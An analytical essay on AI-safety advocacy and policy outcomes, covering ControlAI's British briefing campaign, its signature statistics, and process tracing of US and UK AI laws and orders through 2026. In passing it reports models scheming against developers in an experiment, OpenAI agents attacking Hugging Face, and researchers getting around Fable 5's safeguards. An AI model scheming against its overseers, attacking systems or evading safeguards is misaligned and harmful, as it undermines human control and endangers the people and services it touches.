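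A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. The staff begin by showing the politician the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories, and explain who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. The list also includes the heads of leading AI companies, and politicians are often surprised to find Bill Gates on it. García Martínez avoids opening with the claim that AI could kill everyone, because a politician has little reason to believe a stranger from a campaign group.

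The staff then explain what worries these people. Like MIRI, they stress that developers don't program an AI's behaviour directly. García Martínez uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built" because a politician can repeat it to constituents. The staff may describe an experiment in which models schemed against their developers. They also compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. They bring newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

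Politicians raise some objections repeatedly. One is that company bosses may be exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez responds that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees gave up valuable shares to do the same. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm.

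The meeting leads to a request to sign a short statement. The statement cites the 2023 warning about extinction, praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

The statement is easier to sign than a description of the campaign suggests. Signatories acknowledge only that other people have warned of extinction, and they request a policy the government had already promised. The warning about security is a bolder commitment. ControlAI now asks for a ban on superintelligence in later conversations, but the statement does not call for one, so a signature is not evidence of support for a ban.

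Staff and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez kept the word, reasoning that a few discouraging reactions did not justify abandoning the central message. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and recruitment sped up.

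García Martínez found that a politician's party mattered less than their background, such as having studied computer science or worked on environmental problems. After a parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", the staff started mentioning practical next steps earlier.

### What 125 signatures amount to

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings, according to a comparison of British campaigns that lgonza (2026) and a co-writer published on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists. That is about 0.78 signatures per meeting, which makes the briefings look extremely persuasive.

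That figure is too high, because some people signed without a meeting. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, 48.5 per cent signed. If all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, they would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving at least 47 that were obtained in other ways. Some of these signatories may have followed colleagues, and lgonza estimates that five to ten signed because of emails from constituents.

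The 48.5 per cent also overstates how likely a briefing is to persuade a typical politician, because politicians choose whether to accept a meeting. The example below uses invented numbers to show how large the overstatement could be.

| | Already sympathetic | Others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians invited | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Accept a meeting | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Sign after the meeting | 70 | 6 | 76 |
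| Would sign if everyone had a meeting | 140 | 120 | 260 |

In this example, 76 of the 160 politicians who accept a meeting sign. That is 48 per cent, close to ControlAI's real rate. If all 1,400 had a briefing, only 19 per cent would sign, and that includes sympathetic people who might have signed after a single email.

ControlAI's success rate has risen. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three politicians signed after a briefing, and the later rate implies that about six in ten of those briefed after that signed. Better briefings, encouragement from colleagues, a year of alarming news or late signatures from politicians briefed earlier could explain the rise.

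Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The two Houses have roughly 1,400 members, so about 6.6 per cent had signed. lgonza gives 8.9 per cent, apparently by dividing all 125 signatories by the Westminster total, although 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures. Adding the 279 seats in those legislatures to the total gives about 7.4 per cent.

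Of the four levels of influence, the meetings show access and the signatures show public positions. Two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill followed, but these still fall short of a decision.

### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, including Zero Hour, which seeks a climate and nature law, the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, and the Big Ask, which helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008. To adjust for staff, lgonza divided each campaign's yearly signatures by the number of people who worked on Parliament. The table recalculates this from lgonza's figures and adds a column for the whole staff.

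| Campaign | Signatures per year | Per parliamentary worker | Per member of total staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 94 | 31 | 6–10 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 22–45 | 3 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 17–29 | 15–22 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 6–12 | about 1 |

lgonza concludes that ControlAI's approach produced more support per parliamentary worker than Zero Hour's. The ranges don't establish this, because Zero Hour may have had only one such worker, in which case it did better. The People's Pledge comes out ahead when the calculation includes all staff. That measure is unfair to ControlAI in one way, since some of its staff worked on other countries, but its media and public campaigns may have helped to win signatures too.

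The rate at which ControlAI gathered signatures also depends on when its campaign began. lgonza counts 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez says she and her colleagues began asking for signatures in September 2024. Over 20 months, the rate would be 75 signatures a year, lower than that of the People's Pledge. The People's Pledge also counted only MPs, and about 47 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs.

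lgonza does not adjust the figures for starting advantages, but marks on a chart which of six advantages each campaign had, such as founders with political connections or an established organisation. ControlAI supposedly had none of them. However, it could show politicians a warning signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, which few new campaigns can do. ChatGPT had also made AI a familiar subject. By July 2026 the campaign had a prominent insider as well, since Fortune (2026) reported that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading it.

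Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft, and the article ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. The writers disclose all this and publish their figures, so others can check the calculations. They also compared ControlAI with fairly successful campaigns, which makes it harder for ControlAI to look good. Their evidence supports the modest conclusion that a small group with few connections recruited politicians unusually fast.

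The campaign has had much less access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. The government controls most of what Parliament passes, so one minister's support could matter more than dozens of backbenchers' signatures.

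It is also unclear whether the method works outside Britain. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI on LessWrong, calls Britain the proof of concept for work in the United States, Canada and Germany. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. By lgonza's count, only 18 of these were members, and staff can pass on a warning but can't sign on a member's behalf. In Britain, most of the briefings were with parliamentarians.

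### Why extinction might persuade in private

When the Seismic Foundation asked Americans which messages would make them act, existential risk came last, yet about half of the politicians ControlAI briefs sign a statement that mentions it. These results may not conflict, because the Americans had to rank extinction against messages about jobs and children, while politicians in a briefing hear no competing message. Headlines about extinction persuaded people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, so a theme can rank last and still be persuasive.

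There are several other possible explanations, and nobody has tested any of them in an experiment with politicians.

| Possible explanation | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Sympathetic politicians are more likely to accept a meeting | Untested, though likely when attendance is voluntary |
| A long conversation leaves time to explain the danger | Untested |
| Famous signatories make the warning credible | Untested on politicians; in focus groups, executives' warnings convinced liberals better than conservatives |
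| Colleagues' signatures make it safer to sign | Untested, though recruitment sped up after 40 or 50 signatures |
| Refusing is awkward in person | Untested |
| Politicians see national security as part of their job | Untested |

Self-selection probably explains much of the result, because that explanation doesn't require the briefings to be unusually persuasive. Campaigners also give too little attention to the role of politeness. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are usually too polite to criticise a briefing and treats signatures as a more reliable sign of interest, but politicians may also sign a mild statement to end a meeting pleasantly. Those who did would be unlikely to raise the subject again, so their later speeches and questions in Parliament would help to identify them.

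ControlAI could test some of these explanations while continuing its campaign. It could randomly choose which politicians to invite first, then compare what the early group says in Parliament with what the later group says before it is invited. Counting everyone in the early group, including those who decline, would remove the effect of self-selection. To find out whether the danger of extinction in particular persuades politicians, staff could open a random half of the meetings with it and the other half with cyberattacks or lost jobs, then ask for the same signature at the end.

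## Tracing US decisions from argument to outcome

Political scientists use process tracing to explain why a government made a particular decision. They list the rival causes, work out what record each should have left in drafts, letters and dated statements, and check whether that record exists. A politician's signature on a statement doesn't explain a later government decision.

Some records are stronger evidence of influence than others. Suppose a bill loses its audit clause and a company's lobbyist may be responsible. If so, the lobbyist must have contacted someone involved before the change. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this a hoop test. An explanation that fails it is probably wrong, but passing adds little support because lobbyists contact nearly everyone. Checking whether the new draft repeats an odd phrase from the lobbyist's letter is a smoking-gun test. If the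 phrase is there, the lobbyist almost certainly influenced the draft, but its absence means little because most influence leaves no such trace.

Bayes's rule expresses the difference in numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is right ÷ chance of it if the explanation is wrong)

The table starts from even odds that the lobbyist caused the change. The chances in the second and third columns are invented.

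| Evidence | Chance if the lobbyist caused the change | Chance otherwise | Probability if researchers find it | Probability if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A meeting before the change | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| The lobbyist's odd phrase in the new draft | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

### California's vetoed bill and its successors

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the youth group Encode Justice. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

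Anthropic's influence on the bill's text is the easiest to trace, and the evidence for it is unusually strong. In July 2024 the company asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for advanced models and to stop the attorney general from penalising developers before any harm occurred. In August legislators removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", which is easier to meet. Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals.

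The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That objection probably didn't decide the veto, because he signed SB 53 exactly a year later even though it is also limited to the largest models. SB 53 covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in that it demands less of developers.

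| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, signed 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
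| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine would have started at about $10 million. The burden on companies and the opposition it provoked from them and from California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi explain Newsom's two decisions better than his objection about size does.

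The governor also wanted more evidence, so he asked Li and two other scholars to lead a working group on advanced AI. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In July, Wiener added most of this to SB 53, which until then had been a bill about whistleblowers and public computing power. Few academics have come closer to writing an AI law, although the governor had picked them, and Li had opposed the earlier bill.

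The July draft of SB 53 also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators deleted the requirement in September. Companies had fought audits before, which is consistent with the theory that they were responsible for the deletion but doesn't confirm it.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of the text with language from California's SB 53. The version she signed that December dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies had complained about conflicting state rules, so lobbying may explain the change. Hochul may also have wanted to protect the law from President Trump, who had signed an order against state AI laws about a week earlier. A draft of his order had leaked in November, so the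 dates don't show whether lobbying or the order led to the change.

Advocacy groups won incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but not audits or strong penalties. Critics of AI's present harms gained little, because both laws concern disasters that kill or injure dozens of people or cost at least $1 billion.

LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Newsom signed two more California bills in 2026, both on AI audits. SB 813 has the state designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither bill contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

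SB 813 also shows how slowly an academic idea can turn into legislation. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI companies. Fathom, a nonprofit, later promoted a version of their proposal in California.

### Why preemption failed in the Senate

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Six weeks later the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

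Lobbying and party loyalty both favored the moratorium, so neither explains its defeat. Several industry groups supported it, and Transformer reported days before the vote that the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, had announced a seven-figure advertising campaign. Republicans controlled the Senate, and the White House wanted the moratorium.

Opposition from state officials and children's advocates fits the record better. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote against the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where musicians had won a law against AI imitations of their voices, first negotiated a five-year version with exceptions. She abandoned it the day before the vote, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. She may also have had her own career in mind, since she announced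 a run for governor that August.

Senators were less strongly opposed to the provision than the 99 votes to remove it suggest. With 47 members on the Democratic side, opponents needed only four Republicans, and Transformer had already named six who objected to the provision or were unhappy with it. Once the compromise collapsed, the provision's supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it.

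The argument for acceleration met less resistance in the White House, where only the president had to be persuaded and he already agreed. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, wanted to override state AI laws, and governors and attorneys general had no vote on the decision. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states, which the Senate had refused to do.

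Critics influenced even this order. It asked for a proposed federal law that would override state laws, except those on child safety, which had been one of Blackburn's main concerns.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House still needed Congress or the courts. The table shows how much less each later proposal in Congress required of the states.

| Date | Proposal | What would happen to state AI laws |
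| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Most suspended for ten years, with no federal rules in return |
| June 2025 | Blackburn and Cruz's compromise | Suspended for five years, with exceptions |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws on developing models overridden for three years, with federal safety rules in return |
| December 2026 | Three bills on advanced AI | Stronger state laws stay in force |

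The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the three-year clause in the draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. California's SB 53 imposes the same requirement at the same revenue threshold. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so SB 53 probably influenced the bill that would have overridden it.

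The draft divided safety advocates. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft.

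By December, the three leading bills no longer included the preemption clause. This was a victory for the groups that defended state laws, though Democrats wrote two of the bills alone, and most Democrats had opposed preemption from the start. The people who stopped preemption were mostly elected officials defending their own powers, and academics had little visible role.

### Mythos and the June order

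In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Bullock writes that the Trump administration had spent the previous months dismissing national-security concerns about AI. On 2 June the president signed an order on testing such models. Each possible cause of this change in position should have left different evidence.

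| Possible cause | Record it should have left |
| --- | --- |
| Advocacy | Officials adopt or drop something soon after an advocate asks them to |
| Events | Officials act soon after an incident or release, and the measure fits it |
| Public anger | The measure deals with what voters complain about, and the president publicises it |
| Security officials | They press for action beforehand, and the text gives their agencies power |

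Events and security officials have the most influence on US decisions. Soon after the AI model Mythos was announced, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned bank chiefs about it at an urgent meeting, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The AI order Trump signed covers models with advanced hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which ones qualify. It doesn't mention jobs, children, discrimination or loss of human control.

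Members of Congress had broader worries. At the House roundtable in April, Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min. The order reflected little of that concern.

Public anger doesn't explain this order well. Trump often signs orders in front of the press, but he signed this one in private. The White House also stressed that it was not overseeing all new models, which seems unlikely to reassure angry voters.

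Campaigners for caution were active but came late. In the week of 18 May, when officials had already been negotiating the order for weeks, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. The order provided for testing but not approval. Anthropic influenced the White House by announcing what its model could do, but it also campaigns for regulation, so the effect of the announcement is hard to separate from that of its advocacy.

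The influence of advocates of acceleration is the easiest to trace. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the AI executive order on 21 May, with technology executives present. That day Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called him to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to press accounts collected in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump cancelled the signing and said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

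Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and cyber director Sean Cairncross then revived the order, according to Duncan and Zakrzewski (2026) in *Trump signs order designed to give government early look*. Trump settled the terms at a meeting on 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. The signed version gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* counts those days back from the model's release to "trusted partners", not to the public, and states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing.

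Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the shorter period and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the clause on licensing. That account rests on an unnamed source, but Sacks had made the same objections before the text changed, and he publicly called the 30 days "a game changer". Axios adds that Trump himself was not keen on the first draft, so Sacks may not have had to push hard. The security officials seem to have succeeded in getting an order issued, with most of the wording Sacks wanted.

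Leading AI companies had seen the contents in advance. None of these accounts mentions academics or civil-society groups in the negotiations. Afterwards, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the NSA's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

### How two models went offline

Ten days after the order, the government used a different law to act against Anthropic. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call about something else with White House officials. They told him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day.

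On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The licence requirement covered access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone.

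Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared it a "supply chain risk". The government did not restrict other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that they could find the same software flaws.

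The punishment theory doesn't explain everything, though. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The warning came from an investor with billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic. And on 26 June OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

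The way the controls ended also suggests that security concerns motivated them. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation rejected Anthropic's first fixes and demanded more before the models returned on 1 July. That account comes from a US official, who would have been unlikely to admit to a vendetta against the company. The government probably acted because security officials were alarmed, though hostility to Anthropic may explain why it acted so abruptly. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials accuse Anthropic of knowingly releasing a model that users could manipulate, while Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

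Access was very unequal in this case. Jassy reached the Treasury secretary within hours, while nearly 80 cybersecurity experts had to write an open letter. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes the letter, in which the experts asked the government to lift the controls and assess AI risks openly from then on. The controls ended about two weeks later, but only after the extra fixes, so the letter probably wasn't the reason.

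Sacks's clause against licensing protected companies less than it seemed to. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and by early August it had reportedly finished its voluntary framework but would not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies could no longer refuse to take part. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

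The government could now block a dangerous model, as advocates of caution had wanted, but they had not wanted it to do so in secret, without published standards. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

### The September accord

The next push came in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios, more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment. Early in September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction.

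On 10 September, people familiar with talks among Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the AI safety bill the senators were negotiating. This is unusually direct evidence that a warning about extinction moved senators, two of them Republicans. But the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI had emailed congressional offices the day before to urge Congress to pass "foundational" safety legislation. LaCasse describes both the resignation and the email, which came too close together for their timing to show which mattered more.

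The White House acted first, with a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

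Public anger is a more plausible explanation for the accord than for the June order. Trump signed the accord publicly, alongside company leaders, five weeks before the midterm elections. At the signing, Zuckerberg spoke about the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord may also have been an attempt to prevent legislation, since two senators had demanded a vote on their AI bill two weeks earlier. If so, the companies that signed can be expected to resist binding versions of the same promises.

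In December the administration required the companies to hire outside auditors by the 31st, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The director of national intelligence chairs the task force in charge, so security officials have kept their influence over the subject.

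Outside audits were a ready-made solution of the kind Kingdon described. SB 1047 included them two years before the accord, and before both Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

### Three bills before Congress

Congress had been slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals on advanced AI that were pending by early December.

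| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Adam Schiff (D) | Lori Trahan (D) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | Meeting government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

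All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

The proposed power to slow AI development comes directly from the caution narrative, and it now has one Republican backer. Coxon's warning about self-improving models may have helped, but campaigners had wanted such limits for years. The sponsors published their outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), 16 days after the midterms, so they had probably begun work before they knew the results.

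Public anger explains the timing of these three bills better than their contents. Voters had complained most about data centres and the cost of electricity, but none of the bills is mainly about either. Incidents explain the contents better, because rules on testing and on liability for a model's unintended actions directly address the Hugging Face attack.

Some civil-society groups gained a good deal. The independent testers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts resemble the ones Fathom promoted in California. Fathom's chief executive endorsed the first version of the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Like the accord, the bills would create work for outside experts, including academics who study how to test models.

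Civil-rights groups have had less success. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, had not advanced beyond introduction by August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

Critics of AI's present harms have nevertheless won the only law that Steptoe lists as enacted. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. In June 2026 the House also passed a package that would require chatbots to tell children they are not talking to a human. Both measures protect identifiable victims from harms that are easy to explain, and Congress can pass them without deciding how fast AI should advance.

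## Tracing British and European decisions from argument to outcome

A British prime minister can quickly change the government's view of AI, and two have done so since 2023 without passing a law on advanced AI. The European Union has had an AI law since 2024, and companies that want to weaken it need the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states. As a result, the same arguments have led to different outcomes in Britain and the EU.

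### From a light-touch white paper to Bletchley

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. This white paper, a statement of planned policy, gave existing regulators five principles to apply and proposed no new AI law. Seven months later Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. His government also set up an AI Safety Institute to test the most powerful models.

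*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the shift to a sense of crisis after the release of ChatGPT and similar models, when policymakers came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The order of events fits this explanation, but it also suggests that AI companies helped to spread the alarm.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause |
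| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentions "existential threats" |
| 30 May | Scientists and company heads publish the statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 26 October | Sunak warns that people could lose control of AI, and announces the institute |
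| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

The extinction statement can't have started the change in official language, because the government had mentioned existential threats six days earlier. The meeting with the three chief executives is a more likely cause. All three later signed the statement, so Downing Street probably heard the argument for caution directly from companies that ministers might restrict as a result.

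Campaigners may have shaped the debate before the summit. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) say in *(Un)Stable Diffusions* that the pause letter framed months of media coverage. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* starts earlier, with the controversy that followed ChatGPT's launch, and studies the summit alongside work by the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries. Since other governments were also reacting, Britain would probably have acted on advanced AI without a British campaign.

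Sunak's ambitions help explain why the government chose a summit and an institute. In June 2023 he said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. Hosting a summit served that aim without imposing any duty on companies, which voluntarily let the institute test their models. Sunak said in his October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and in February 2024 his government confirmed the white paper's approach. Cheung is therefore right that the government changed its priorities and institutions without changing the law.

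Critics of AI's present harms seem to have had less influence on the summit's agenda, since they protested against its guest list. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, contrasts the headlines about extinction with AI's effects on newspapers, film-making and the online spaces where people share knowledge. Cheung also asks whose interests governments have in mind when they regulate in the public interest.

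Powell and McKelvey, in *AI policymaking as drama*, reflect on their own part in British and Canadian consultations on AI. They think that consultations let researchers contribute, but that hype and a sense of inevitability tend to dominate. Their experience is evidence of what access is like for critical scholars, but it can't explain why Sunak chose the summit. A researcher would need Downing Street's papers from May and early June 2023 to explain that.

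### A bill that never came

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

Ministers began to talk about acceleration instead. In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech* (2025), the technology secretary recalled how Soviet officials copied an American microchip and lost the chip race. He concluded that Britain "must think like the US, not act like the USSR". His successor described "a race for the future" in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026). In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (June 2026), she was still promising to "win for Britain on AI", though she also mentioned dealing with the risks.

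In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so the change was a bigger setback for critics focused on AI's present harms than for advocates of caution. Kyle announced it three days after Vice President Vance had attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. Ministers may have wanted to please Washington, but they had probably chosen the new name before Vance spoke.

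A bill that is never introduced is harder to trace than California's SB 1047, because it leaves no amendments or votes to examine. Journalists reported in 2025 that British ministers were waiting to see what the Trump administration would do, and later that they wanted a wider bill that also covered copyright. Whatever the reason, opponents of regulation got the outcome they wanted without needing to win a vote.

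Parliament did legislate against one present harm through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent.

### ControlAI's bill

Andy Burnham, also Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. His government disbanded the technology department, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026), but he appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Luciana Berger of ControlAI told Ahmed (2026) that this was a significant sign of his priorities.

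ControlAI, which had briefed politicians and collected their signatures, also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by evading or overriding human authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban.

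Researchers rarely have such clear proof of who wrote a bill. But Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach.

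Those 70 names are still evidence that ControlAI had made progress. By May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed ControlAI's much milder statement. If all 70 were among them, about three-quarters of the 93 were willing to go further.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to develop an advanced language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but probably not prosecution, and training on licensed material is lawful.

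Copyright law also doesn't address whether people can control the resulting model, so it is a poor substitute for a safety law. Narayan did leave himself room to change position. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, an answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirmed that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

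### What Burnham said, and what he left out

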